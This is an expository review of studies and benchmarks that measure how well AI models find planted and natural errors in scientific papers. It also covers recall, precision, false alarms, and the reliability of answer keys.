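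An error's severity is also easy to confuse with its visibility. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors at three levels in 30 astrophysics and machine-learning papers. For mathematical errors, the levels ran from a flipped sign on a minor term, to a dropped normalization, to an equation whose physical units can't match. For general errors, they ran from a typo to a contradiction between the abstract and the body. Detection rates rose with the level for almost every system, but this doesn't show that more serious errors are easier to find. The highest level consists of blatant errors, which are easy to see whatever their consequences, while the lowest includes sign errors, which can be fatal, as they were in OpenAI's manuscripts.

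Knowledge that a paper leaves unstated can help or hinder a model's check, depending on whether the model has it. One published AI paper reported using the first 15 million pairs of a dataset that it said had 30 million. The checker in *To Err Is Human* objected that the dataset has only about 0.3 million pairs. It had no search tool, so the information must have come from its training. o3, on the other hand, criticized the porous-materials paper for calling a reaction fully reversible at room temperature. Chemists generally accept that description when energy barriers are as low as the ones in that paper, but o3 apparently lacked this knowledge or didn't apply it.

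### Judging the damage

A checker that finds an error still has to decide whether it matters. *To Err Is Human* tested this on a large scale. One instance of GPT-5 looked for objective mistakes, and a second checked each report, removed false alarms and marked potentially substantive mistakes. The study defines these as mistakes that could change some of a paper's results or their interpretation, or confuse a typical reader in a way that isn't obvious. This category is broader than errors that invalidate a conclusion, since a reader can be confused about something that doesn't affect the conclusion.

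The checker processed 2,500 papers from two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and the journal TMLR. It reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers and an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. It reported at least one potentially substantive mistake in about 27% of the papers (23.8% for ICLR, 30.8% for NeurIPS and 36.0% for TMLR). More than half of all reported mistakes were in mathematics or formulas.

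The researchers then checked 60 papers in which the checker had marked at least one mistake as potentially substantive. They confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it reported in these papers, a precision of 83.2%. This is far higher than o3's 6.1% on SPOT, but the researchers counted any real mistake, however small, while SPOT counted only those in its answer key.

The checker and the human reviewers often agreed about which of the 263 confirmed mistakes were substantive. The checker marked 76 as substantive and the reviewers marked 86, with 62 in common. Including the mistakes both considered minor, they agreed on 225, or 86%. Because most mistakes were minor, much of this agreement would occur by chance. Correcting for that gives a score of about 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

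The checker missed 24 of the mistakes that people considered substantive. One paper incorrectly states that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices is always positive semidefinite. The checker caught this mistake but called it minor, while the human reviewer considered it substantive. Another paper divides by a probability density in a case where the ratio doesn't exist, which invalidates three of its four main theoretical results. Both the checker and the human reviewer recognized how serious this mistake was.

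The human reviewers also disagreed about severity, so the count of 86 is uncertain. The proportion of papers with an invalidating error could be well below 27%, because the study's definition is broader than that and some reports are false alarms. It could also be higher than the checker's reports suggest, because the checker missed 40% of the 90 planted errors. According to the study, most of the mistakes leave the main conclusions unchanged.

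The checker found 67% of the planted errors in mathematics and formulas but only 54% of the wrong cross-references, which are very superficial errors. These results are not evidence that surface errors are easier to find. There were few errors of each kind, so the difference may be due to chance.

The checker also tried to correct the mistakes it found, which is the first step of the test for invalidating errors. It proposed fixes for 207 of the 240 confirmed mistakes, and people judged 157 of those fixes correct. For the other 33, it reported that there was no immediate fix, often because the paper would need substantial rewriting. A mistake that a small correction can't fix is more likely to be serious, so a failed attempt at a fix may be a useful warning sign.

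Reviewers usually order their comments by importance, and models do this as well as people. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of reviews by language models, models and human reviewers almost always put critical flaws before minor ones. Some models also caught more critical flaws than the human reviewers. The flaws that reviewers invented were all minor. In 2025, however, o3 invented a serious one when it said that the two acid concentrations, which were fine, invalidated the claimed optimum.

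### Reviews of papers with faulty reasoning

In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) asked whether a break in a paper's reasoning changes the review it receives. They model a paper as a hierarchy in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support the paper's findings. A paper is sound only if every level supports the one above it.

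They used GPT-4o-mini to break this support in 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing, producing 391 faulty versions. Some edits turned a correlation into a cause or removed the conditions of a finding. Others added an improvement nobody had measured, or weakened a result so that it no longer supported the conclusion, for example by changing a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807. For comparison, they made 540 versions with harmless changes, such as British spelling, minor language errors or a different layout.

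Twelve automatic reviewers, based on models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, then reviewed the original and altered papers. If they had detected the faulty reasoning, they should have written more critical reviews, focused more on soundness and given lower scores. None of the twelve reacted significantly more to faulty reasoning than to harmless changes on any of these measures.

The measures were able to detect a reaction. Dycke and Gurevych simulated an ideal reviewer by paraphrasing existing reviews, adding a comment about the planted fault and lowering the score. Its reaction to faulty reasoning differed from its reaction to harmless changes by 1.7 standard deviations. For the real reviewers, the difference was at most 0.13.

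The result doesn't show that the reviewers missed every fault, because their reviews varied a lot even when the content stayed the same. After harmless changes, only 27% to 57% of the statements in a review matched those in the review of the original, so a single new criticism could easily go undetected. Three annotators judged that 90% of the edits they examined made the paper unsound, but they agreed only weakly about this. The study also had no human comparison, so we don't know how much an added phrase or one weaker number would have changed a person's review.

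A later study, *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026), looked for the planted faults directly. It trained a small model to keep a log as it reads, marking each claim as unverified, supported, weak or invalid and changing the status when it finds new evidence. A checker would need to do something similar to trace the consequences of an error. The model's reviews identified 27% of the planted faults, compared with 21% for the best competing system. Both systems missed most of the faults, though much larger models might do better.

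The first experiment shows that a favorable review from these older models was poor evidence that the paper's reasoning was sound. Neither experiment can show that invalidating errors are harder to find than surface faults. British spelling is not an error, so a reviewer that ignores it hasn't missed one.

### Errors that survive to publication

The detection rate on published papers may also be low because authors, colleagues and peer reviewers have already removed many of the errors that were easy to find. They care more about errors that threaten the conclusion than about typos, so the invalidating errors that remain should be unusually hard to find.

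A small calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a set of drafts contains 100 invalidating errors and 100 surface faults, and half of each are easy to find. Before publication, people remove 45 of the 50 easy invalidating errors, but only 10 of the 50 easy surface faults, and none of the hard errors of either kind. If a checker then finds 90% of the remaining easy errors and 30% of the hard ones, it finds 35% of the invalidating errors in the published papers and 57% of the surface faults, although both kinds were equally easy to find in the drafts.

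This objection applies to SPOT, because all its errors were still in the papers when they became public. Many of the papers had also passed peer review. Models' low scores on SPOT are relevant to checking the published literature, but they may underestimate how well a model would check first drafts.

Planting errors avoids this kind of selection but can introduce another. The first errors planted for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* were so basic that the models found nearly all of them, and the author replaced them with subtler ones, including the deletions. *FLAWS* (2025) has an additional set that excludes errors that models found too easily. Recall in both tests therefore partly reflects how difficult the researchers chose to make the errors.

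The bias can also go the other way, because language models wrote the planted errors in several of these tests. Nguyen and colleagues warn that such errors may be the kind that other language models notice. A better test of whether severity makes an error harder to find would use pairs of papers with the same slip in the same kind of formula, where the conclusion depends on the formula in one paper and nothing depends on it in the other. Any difference in recall would then come from the error's role rather than its appearance.

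## How many planted errors models find

Most of the evidence on recall comes from tests with planted errors, and the published results range from 12% to 99%. Models have improved a great deal, but the results also depend on how each team created the errors and what it asked the models to do.

### How FLAWS was made

*FLAWS*, released in November 2025, tests whether models can find errors that break a paper's main claims. The researchers used two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5, to insert such errors into 623 papers from ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. All the papers had appeared online after January 2025, so the tested models were unlikely to have been trained on them.

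Suppose a planting model receives a sound version of the drug trial, in which the researchers followed all 200 patients. It lists the paper's main claims, such as "The drug raises the chance of improvement." For each claim, it then rewrites one or more passages so that the paper no longer supports the claim. It might change the methods section to read "We compared improvement among the patients who completed all twelve weeks" and add 50 dropouts to the diagram. Under its instructions, the flaw must be conceptual, fit the surrounding text, and be detectable from the paper alone.

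A fresh copy of the planting model first discards errors that the altered wording gives away or that only repeat a limitation already stated in the paper, then discards those it considers too easy. A program inserts the altered passages into the paper's source file and drops an error if it can't locate the text to replace. The planting model then lists every passage that the change affects, since one altered sentence can make others wrong. Finally, a fresh copy looks for the error in the altered paper, and the team discards the error if the copy finds it.

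| Errors left after each step | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| Valid, according to the model | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| Not too easy, according to the model | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| Inserted into the source file | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| Not found again by the planting model | 1,560 | 632 |
| In a paper that still compiles as a PDF | 1,287 | 468 |
| One per paper, chosen at random | 448 | 265 |

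The two models wrote 13,179 errors, of which 713 reached the final test. Human reviewers checked 59 errors from each model and found that 53 of Gemini's and 57 of GPT 5's were valid scientific errors. The others restated an assumption or pointed to a limitation already implicit in the paper. If the same proportions hold for the whole test, about 55 of the 713 are not valid errors, and even a perfect checker might not report them.

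The tested models read the damaged papers as PDFs. They can return up to ten passages that they think contain an error, with the most significant first. A model gets credit if any of them matches a passage that the planted error affects. A program measures the match by counting the word insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one passage into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of word changes ÷ length of the longer passage)

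Suppose a model quotes the altered sentence from the drug trial as "compared improvement among patients who completed twelve weeks". The quote leaves out three of the sentence's eleven words, so the similarity is 1 − 3/11 = 0.73. The program counts any similarity above 0.5 as a match. A language model also judges whether the quote matches, and a match by either method is enough.

This scoring mainly measures *localization*, which means finding where an error is. A model can get credit for quoting the right sentence even if it objects for the wrong reason. The scoring seems reliable as a measure of localization, since it matched the human annotators' verdict in 246 of the 253 cases where the annotators agreed with each other.

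### What five models found in FLAWS

GPT 5 did best of the five models on *FLAWS*. The passage it ranked first was a right one for 9.0% of the errors, and one of its ten passages was right for 39.1%. (These are ten guesses from a single run, whereas pass@10 would count ten separate runs.)

| Model | 1 guess | 3 guesses | 6 guesses | 10 guesses | Typical number of guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
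| GPT 5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 30.0% | 39.1% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 28.3% | 35.2% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 21.5% | 23.4% | 4–5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 20.1% | 21.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.4% | 19.8% | 4 |

When allowed up to ten guesses, GPT 5 found twice as many errors as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it made about twice as many guesses. With three guesses each, the gap is only 3.5 percentage points. GPT 5 or DeepSeek would be better for someone with time to read a long list, but Grok 4 would do about as well for someone who reads only the first guess.

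Scores for a single guess are low partly because the test counts only the planted error as correct. If a model ranks a genuine mistake first and the planted one second, its first guess counts as a failure. The team limited this problem by choosing papers that peer reviewers had accepted, but accepted papers also contain errors.

### The rise from 30% to 99%

A single test that covers many generations of models is better evidence of progress. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, introduced such a test for policy evaluation papers, which estimate the effect of a policy such as a tax, a subsidy or a law. The two economists needed it because their project had used AI to write 1,000 such papers between January and April 2026, and paying experts to review them all would have cost too much.

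Their test uses a codebook called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), which lists types of error that such a paper can have. They expect to keep revising it, and compare it to the International Classification of Diseases, which has been revised many times. By September 2026 they had results for 80 checker configurations. The recall figures cover only the types of error listed in CRED.

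In early 2025, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, found about 30% of the planted errors. By February 2026 the best models found about 83%, and in July 2026 OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%.

The 99% applies to papers with a single error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that recall falls when a paper contains more than one, though they measured this on 18 configurations that don't include all the newest models. Many papers have several errors (the checker in *To Err Is Human* reported nearly five per paper). Even if recall didn't fall, a checker that finds each error with a probability of 83% would find all five errors in a paper only 39% of the time, assuming its misses were independent. At 99%, it would find all five 95% of the time.

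The 99% also doesn't measure how many false reports the model made. To check precision, an expert judged findings from an older model, Codex 5.5 on its "high" setting, which had the best recall when the economists selected it. A checker can raise its recall by reporting more, so the older model's precision may not apply to Codex 5.6 Sol.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also looked at *calibration*, the match between a checker's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated checker gives 100 reports a confidence of 90%, about 90 of them are correct. An editor could use well-calibrated scores to send only the uncertain cases to a human reviewer, but the scores in this test were too poorly calibrated for that.

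Prices fell even faster than recall rose. The lowest price of reaching 50% recall fell by a factor of about 90 within a year, so a check that had cost $9 would now cost ten cents. The lowest price of reaching 20% recall fell by a factor of more than 400 in eight months. Combinations of several models, mostly open-weight ones, were especially good value. A check that finds one error in five can't show that a paper is free of errors, but at these prices it could help someone with 1,000 papers decide which to read first.

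### Clinical trials and human reviewers

Some models have also reached very high recall on medical papers. In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted a preprint on medRxiv. Гоменюк (2026) reports in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, on the Russian science site N+1, that the team tested 15 models on two sets of manuscripts about clinical trials. The models found 53% to 99% of the errors, compared with about 27% for human reviewers, and averaged between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes per review.

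The figure for human reviewers comes from a 2008 experiment. Researchers planted nine major and five minor errors in three reports of randomized trials, including flaws in how the trials assigned patients to groups. They sent the altered papers to 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about the failings of peer review, between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper. On average they found 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors. The standard deviation for the lowest average was 1.9, so some reviewers found four or five and others none or one. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* cites the experiment as evidence that reviewers are usually poor at spotting major flaws in trials.

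Those averages are 29% to 33% of the major errors, slightly above the 27% in reports on the new preprint. The 27% figure may include the minor errors.

Rust's team reused these papers as its first set. The experiment had been public for 18 years, so the models may have read about the errors in training. The second set therefore consists of randomized trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. Geekweek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish article on the preprint, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors overall and up to 99% in the newer papers. If it had relied mainly on memory, it should have done worse on the newer papers. A model may still have learned the 14 types from the old experiment, but any good guide to reviewing trials would teach it most of them.

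Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, graded the reviews against a fixed answer key without being told which model wrote each one. Anthropic makes both judges and the winning model, and a judge may give higher scores to its own family's style even when the source is hidden. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was close behind with 94%, so the high scores are not limited to Anthropic's models. Judges can also be too generous to every model, as they were in the test on figures that disagree with the text. A fixed key makes this less likely because the judge only has to decide whether a review mentions a particular error.

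The comparison with people has two weaknesses. Geekweek Interia points out that the reviewers in 2008 did not know that anyone had planted errors. They were writing ordinary reviews, which also cover a paper's importance and style, and they may have noticed problems they didn't mention. The comparison is fair only if the models also wrote ordinary reviews without a hint that errors had been planted.

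Journals also rarely rely on one reviewer. If three reviewers each find 27% of the errors and their misses are unrelated, together they find 1 − 0.73³ = 61%, which is far below 96% but above the weakest model's 53%. They would find fewer if they all overlooked the same errors.

### How much the instruction matters

The first tests already showed that the wording of the request affects what a model finds. For *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) wrote 13 short computer science papers, each with one deliberate error, and gave them to GPT-4. In a pilot, asking the model to look for errors had worked better than asking it to "write a review". They then compared three ways of asking, collecting three answers from the model for each.

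| Instruction | Papers with the error found at least once | Single answers that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Check each claim and report any that is false | 5 of 13 | 13 of 39 |
| The same, after one worked example | 6 of 13 | 13 of 39 |
| Check the paper a few sentences at a time | 7 of 13 | 19 of 39 |

Reading a few sentences at a time worked best, perhaps because the model had to judge each main claim separately. Each instruction led to false alarms on only one paper. Eight other models from 2023, including Google's Bard, found none of the 13 errors.

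The worked example was a paper claiming that every method of searching a sorted list of *m* numbers needs at least √*m* comparisons in the worst case, which is 1,000 for a list of a million. Binary search, which halves the list at every step, needs only about 20, but a reader would have to know this already because nothing in the paper reveals it. The six papers on which GPT-4 failed also left out the complete proof, so the model had to supply the relevant knowledge itself.

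Liu and Shah's model found the planted error in 7 of 13 papers, which they considered comparable to the success rate of human reviewers. But this total combines nine answers per paper, and the papers were only a few paragraphs long. In a single answer to the plain request, the model found the error a third of the time.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, measured the effect of the instruction on reviews of full manuscripts. He planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR and kept the evidence that contradicted each one. For example, an abstract might claim a 2.5-fold speed-up while the results section still gave 2.25. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed the papers and got credit for an error only if they identified both where it was and what was wrong.

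The two models found an average of 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review. They found 22.2% when one added sentence told them to check the numbers in the abstract against the tables and the descriptions of figures against the images. That sentence pointed them to where many of the errors were, rather than just reminding them to be careful.

Detection rates varied greatly by type of error. In ordinary reviews of the text alone, Pixtral-Large found 67% of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" improvement with a P value of 0.08, and 36% of the conflicting numbers. Qwen found 28% and 1%, respectively. Neither found any of the reversed trends, such as "accuracy degrades with depth" in a paper whose tables show it improving. Pixtral-Large had also proposed the planted errors and judged the reviews, which may have raised its scores. Alharbi rechecked 63 of its judgments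 and agreed with 92%.

Adding the figures made both models worse at finding errors in ordinary reviews. Half of the reviews they wrote without the figures described the figures anyway. The models also gave every group of papers an average score of at least 7 out of 10, including papers that human reviewers scored 3.4 on average. Models that write reviews like these are not comparing a paper's claims with its evidence, and adding one more sentence to the request can help only to a limited extent.

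The effect may differ for stronger models. In the figure test, which used newer models, asking them to check for contradictions made little difference, while naming the figure helped much more. In both experiments, the gain seems to depend on how much the request reveals about where the error is.

### Why the scores differ so much

The same model can score very differently on different tests. GPT 5 found 39% of the planted errors in *FLAWS*, 60% of those in *To Err Is Human*, and 64% of the planted inconsistencies in Lovering and colleagues' long documents.

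One reason is that some teams remove the easy errors. In *FLAWS*, GPT 5 discarded 81% of its valid errors as too easy before the last filter. It then searched for the 1,358 that reached that filter and found 726 (53%), which the team removed. In the final test, GPT 5 found 31% of its own remaining errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 47% of its own errors at the last filter and 23% in the final test. The two stages also differed in other ways, since at the filter the models read the source file instead of the PDF and were told that someone had broken a claim. But removing the errors a model has just found is bound to lower that model's score.

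All five models found a smaller share of the errors planted by GPT 5 than of those planted by Gemini. DeepSeek, which planted none, found 39% of Gemini's and 28% of GPT 5's. GPT 5 may write subtler errors, or it may just have been stricter about which ones it kept.

People can also write errors that are hard to find. In *SciReview*, a benchmark presented at ICML 2026, experts put a few errors into research texts that other experts had written. The errors had to be conceptual, plausible in context and serious in their consequences. The protocol excluded mistakes that a reader could catch by looking up a fact, and it used several leading models to sort the errors by difficulty. Of the three models tested, GPT-5.4 had the highest average recall, 62%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model found every error in at most one text.

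*SciReview* also scores models under a stricter rule, where one false report disqualifies the whole run. Under this rule, GPT-5.4 drops from 62% to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 45%. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on whether the user cares more about missed errors or false reports.

Here are the main tests side by side:

| Test | Papers | Errors | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Shah, 2023 | 13 very short papers | Written by the researchers | GPT-4, 54% with nine answers per paper |
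| *FLAWS*, 2025 | Machine learning | Written by two models, easy ones removed | GPT 5, 39% with ten guesses |
| *SciReview*, 2026 | Texts by experts | Written by experts, sorted by difficulty | GPT-5.4, 62% |
| Alharbi, 2026 | Machine learning | Proposed by a model, checked for detectability | Pixtral-Large, 25% when told to verify |
| Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026 | Policy evaluation | Types from a codebook, one per paper | Codex 5.6 Sol, 99% |
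| Rust's team, 2026 | Clinical trials | 14 types known since 2008 | Claude Opus 5.5, 96% |

The two highest scores come from tests with a fixed list of error types. *FLAWS* has no such list, because the models that planted its errors tailored each one to a claim in a particular paper. A person or a model checking a clinical trial can go through standard questions, such as how the researchers assigned patients to groups and how many dropped out, but no checklist contains the question that exposes a faulty step in a new algorithm.

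A paper's field may also affect how many errors models find. Reports of randomized trials follow a common structure, and detailed public guides describe what they should contain. Policy evaluations use a fairly small set of statistical methods. Machine-learning papers often define their own methods and notation, which a checker has to learn before it can notice errors. But the two tests with high scores also used the newest models, so we can't separate the effect of the field from that of the model.

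### Which comparisons are fair

Comparing models within one test is usually fair, since they all face the same errors under the same scoring rule. But a model that planted or filtered some of the errors needs separate treatment. *FLAWS* left such models' results on those errors out of its overall ranking, and GPT 5 still came first.

The best evidence for a real rise in recall comes from comparing older and newer models on the same test. On CRED, the best result rose by nearly 70 percentage points between early 2025 and July 2026. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 on Lovering and colleagues' documents was smaller, at 12 points, but these documents are longer on average than most papers. The difference between 39% on *FLAWS* in 2025 and 99% on CRED in 2026 doesn't show how fast models improved, because the errors, the papers and the scoring rules all changed along with the model.

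Results on planted and natural errors are also hard to compare. The first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors in CRED, and around the same time o3 found 21% of the acknowledged errors in SPOT. These figures are similar, but SPOT covers many fields and includes duplicated images, which o3 never found. A 2026 model that scores 99% on CRED might do much worse on errors that authors and reviewers overlooked.

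CRED's single-error papers can hardly measure further progress because only one error in a hundred is left to find. *FLAWS* leaves more room for progress, but its damaged papers have been public since late 2025. The training data of later models may include both the damaged and the original version of a paper, so a model could find the error by recalling the difference.

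## False alarms and uncertain answer keys

A checker could reach 100% recall by flagging every paper. An editor who receives a flagged paper therefore also needs to know how often the checker flags sound papers and how common flawed papers are.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose an editor gives a checker 1,000 papers, 100 of which contain an invalidating error. The checker flags 99% of the flawed papers and 20% of the sound ones.

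| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalidating error | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Sound | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| **All** | **279** | **721** | **1,000** |

Only 99 of the 279 flags, or 35%, are right. If the editor rejected every flagged paper, nearly two-thirds of the rejections would be mistakes. The checker is still useful, because the editor can find 99 of the 100 flawed papers by reading 279 papers closely instead of 1,000.

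The next table shows the share of flags that are right under other assumptions, with recall fixed at 99%.

| Papers with an invalidating error | 20% of sound papers flagged | 5% flagged | 1% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 68% | 89% | 98% |
| 10% | 35% | 69% | 92% |
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 50% |

Better recall would hardly help. In the original example, finding all 100 flawed papers would raise the share of flags that are correct from 35% to 36%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 20% to 5% would nearly double that share.

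The share of flawed papers also changes over time. MathArena, a project that tests language models on mathematics, had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of arXiv papers and search for counterexamples. Tim Gehrunger, who worked on the study, writes in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the model reported major errors in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026. For 137 papers from the following two months, the rate was 1.5%, or only two papers. Gehrunger thinks some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. Models may also have more trouble finding errors in AI-generated arguments, which are more common in recent papers.

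If those were the true rates, only 7% of the flags from the editor's checker would be correct, down from 24%. An editor would therefore have more reason to doubt a flag if all authors used good checkers before submitting, unless they had also rewritten the passages that set off false alarms.

Even a correct counterexample may not affect a paper's conclusion. The model reported counterexamples for 64% of the 656 papers. Most were "edge" cases, where the intended meaning is clear but the literal wording has a gap, or minor errors that are simple to fix. Only about one in eleven of the papers with counterexamples had a major error, one that requires reworking a central claim.

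False alarms do less damage to totals than to verdicts on single papers. A researcher who knows a checker's recall and false-alarm rate can estimate how many papers are flawed without knowing which ones:

share flawed = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

In the editor's case, this gives (27.9% − 20%) ÷ (99% − 20%) = 10%, the correct figure. But the estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the researcher believed that rate was 25%, they would estimate from the same flags that only 4% of the papers were flawed.

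A trend can also be real when some of the reported mistakes are false alarms. The checker in *To Err Is Human* reported an average of 3.8 mistakes per NeurIPS paper for 2021 and 5.9 for 2025, according to 程 (2026) in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, an article on the Chinese news site ifeng. If the study's precision of 83% holds for the 2025 papers, about one of the 5.9 reported mistakes per paper is a false alarm, which is too few to explain the rise of 2.1.

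### The astrophysics audit of November 2026

In November 2026, the entrepreneur Casey Handmer published the results of a project that used Claude Opus 5.5 to look for errors in astrophysics papers. According to the announcement, the project indexed about 150,000 papers, audited 50,000 and found nearly 1,000 major errors, most still uncorrected. The project's website lists 872.

The 872 errors came from 659 papers, or 1.3 per paper. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that the project screened most of its 50,000 papers only for things like copied text, retractions and leftover chatbot phrases, and found very little. It checked the 200 most-cited papers in detail and later added 459 more. Dividing the 872 errors by 50,000 would give fewer than two errors per hundred papers, making errors look much rarer than they were in the papers checked in detail.

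Durrett is a computer scientist who works with astronomers. He asked a colleague, the computational astrophysicist Paul Torrey of the University of Virginia, to look at a few entries about papers Torrey knew.

The first entry on the list is about a 2015 paper by Ma, Hopkins and colleagues on how the metal content of galaxies depends on their mass. Astronomers call every element heavier than helium a metal, and they estimate a galaxy's metal content from its light with a conversion formula called a calibration. Different calibrations give different values. The paper reports that its simulated galaxies match observations across cosmic history. Claude objected that the match relies on using different calibrations for different periods.

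Torrey thought the paper's wording was perhaps generous but backed by evidence, and not an error. He also criticized the "correct" claim that the website offered in its place, saying it was barely readable and put too much weight on one calibration, when astronomers generally avoid relying on a single one because of known uncertainties. Torrey had no obvious reason to defend the paper, since he is an author on one of the papers that criticize its claim.

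The other example is the fourth entry, on a 2018 paper by Hopkins, Wetzel and colleagues about simulating exploding stars. An explosion pushes gas outward in all directions, and the pushes cancel, so total momentum stays the same. A simulation should keep that total unchanged when it divides the explosion among neighboring parcels of gas. According to the entry, the paper's claim of exact conservation fails because its method boosts each neighbor's share separately.

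The objection sounds plausible. Pushes of +1 and −1 cancel, but if the method doubles one and triples the other, the result is 2 − 3 = −1. However confident a short website entry sounds, someone still has to work out how the method calculates the boosts and at which step the authors say momentum is conserved to decide whether this happens in the paper.

Durrett concludes that many of the 872 reported errors are the model's mistakes, and that experts spotted them quickly. This is good evidence against citing the total as a count of errors in astrophysics. Estimating the project's precision would require a random sample, because Torrey looked at only a few entries and chose papers he knew. If specialists judged 50 random entries and confirmed 40, the 95% confidence interval for precision would run from 67% to 89%, or roughly 580 to 780 real errors among the 872.

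At two hours an entry, checking the whole list would take a specialist about 1,740 hours, most of a working year. Durrett supports using AI to fix errors in the literature, but complains that in this case people have spent their time fixing the AI's errors instead.

### Errors, limitations and defensible choices

Torrey objected to the first entry because it described a matter of judgment. Checkers often report such matters as errors, along with weaknesses the authors have already admitted.

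An *error* is a statement or step that is wrong whatever approach one prefers. If the drug trial's authors write that 36 of 60 is 66%, anyone can show with a calculator that this is wrong. But only the authors may know whether the mistake also affects the analysis behind the printed percentage. Readers can often establish that a paper contains an error without being able to tell how much of the paper it affects.

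An *admitted limitation* is a weakness that the authors point out themselves. They might write that they followed patients for only twelve weeks and can't say whether the benefit lasts. A checker that reports the short trial as a flaw repeats what the paper already says. A careful reader should still compare the admission with the conclusion, because authors sometimes admit a weakness and ignore it later. The methods section of the original trial states that the analysis covers only patients who finished, so the abstract is still wrong to claim a benefit for everyone with the disease.

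A *defensible choice* is a decision on which competent specialists differ, such as whether a patient in a drug trial must drop five or ten points on the symptom scale to count as improved. The authors can often make the disagreement irrelevant by repeating the analysis with the other threshold. If the drug does better with both thresholds, the choice doesn't affect the conclusion. If it does better only with ten points, the conclusion should mention the threshold.

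The same report can belong to a different category in another paper. Mixing two calibrations is a defensible choice if the authors explain it and other combinations give similar results. If they claim to have used a single calibration throughout, mixing two is an error, and readers can see the contradiction without being astronomers.

These distinctions greatly affect precision. Suppose a checker flags three errors, four admitted limitations and three defensible choices in a paper. Its precision is 30% if only errors count, 70% if limitations count too, and 100% if the grader accepts any reasonable criticism.

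### When the answer key is wrong

An answer key can also omit real errors, which then count as false alarms when a model reports them. The 136 inconsistencies that gpt-5 found in computational linguistics papers would all have counted as false alarms under a key that listed only the authors' corrections. SPOT uses such a key, so o3's true precision there may be higher than 6.1%.

Answer keys for published papers are probably far from complete in some fields. According to Castillo-Ramirez, journals rarely publish corrections, and mathematicians know of many mistakes that nobody has written down. He would like each paper to have a public record of reported mistakes, showing which ones someone has confirmed or fixed. Such records would also make better answer keys, since they would include errors that authors never corrected.

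The answer key can also be wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), faculty and graduate researchers reviewed the questions, official solutions and model answers in six widely used physics tests. Most of the answers they examined that had been marked wrong were marked that way because the official solution was wrong, the question was ambiguous, or the grader made a mistake. *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (The News International, 2026) reports that only 12 of the 250 answers marked wrong contained a genuine physics error.

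After the experts corrected the solutions and repaired or removed faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on one test and from 61.0% to 87.2% on another. The before and after scores don't cover exactly the same questions. The 250 answers had all been marked wrong, so they also can't show how often the old keys had accepted a wrong answer. But these questions had a definite final answer, so their keys should have been fairly easy to write, and it is much harder to correctly list everything wrong with a 30-page paper.

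### Withdrawn papers as an answer key

When authors withdraw a paper from arXiv, they can leave a note explaining why. These notes are an easy source of known, serious errors. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) used them to build a test much larger than SPOT.

Zhang and Abernethy started with 6,018 papers that authors had withdrawn over critical errors. Many of the withdrawal notes were too vague to serve as an answer key, such as "This paper has been withdrawn due to some mistakes". Gemini 2.5 Flash picked out 2,190 notes that seemed to specify the error. Zhang and Abernethy then checked these by hand and removed errors that a reader could not find in the manuscript, such as a bug in the code or a mistake in a cited paper. They also removed a group of notes that all blamed "a crucial sign error in equation 1", apparently a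 template that arXiv had once supplied. This left 1,225 papers, about a fifth of the original set. The test used a random 245 of them, about half in mathematics and 29% in physics.

Five models from spring 2025 received the same short instruction to list up to five critical problems that would invalidate a paper's conclusions, with a location and an explanation for each. They could ignore minor issues and properly acknowledged limitations. Each model read every paper once as a PDF and, if available, once as LaTeX, the source text used to typeset a paper. The LaTeX preserved formulas exactly but came without the images. For the 12% of papers without LaTeX, the PDF result counted in both tests. The models had no web search because they might have found the withdrawal notes online.

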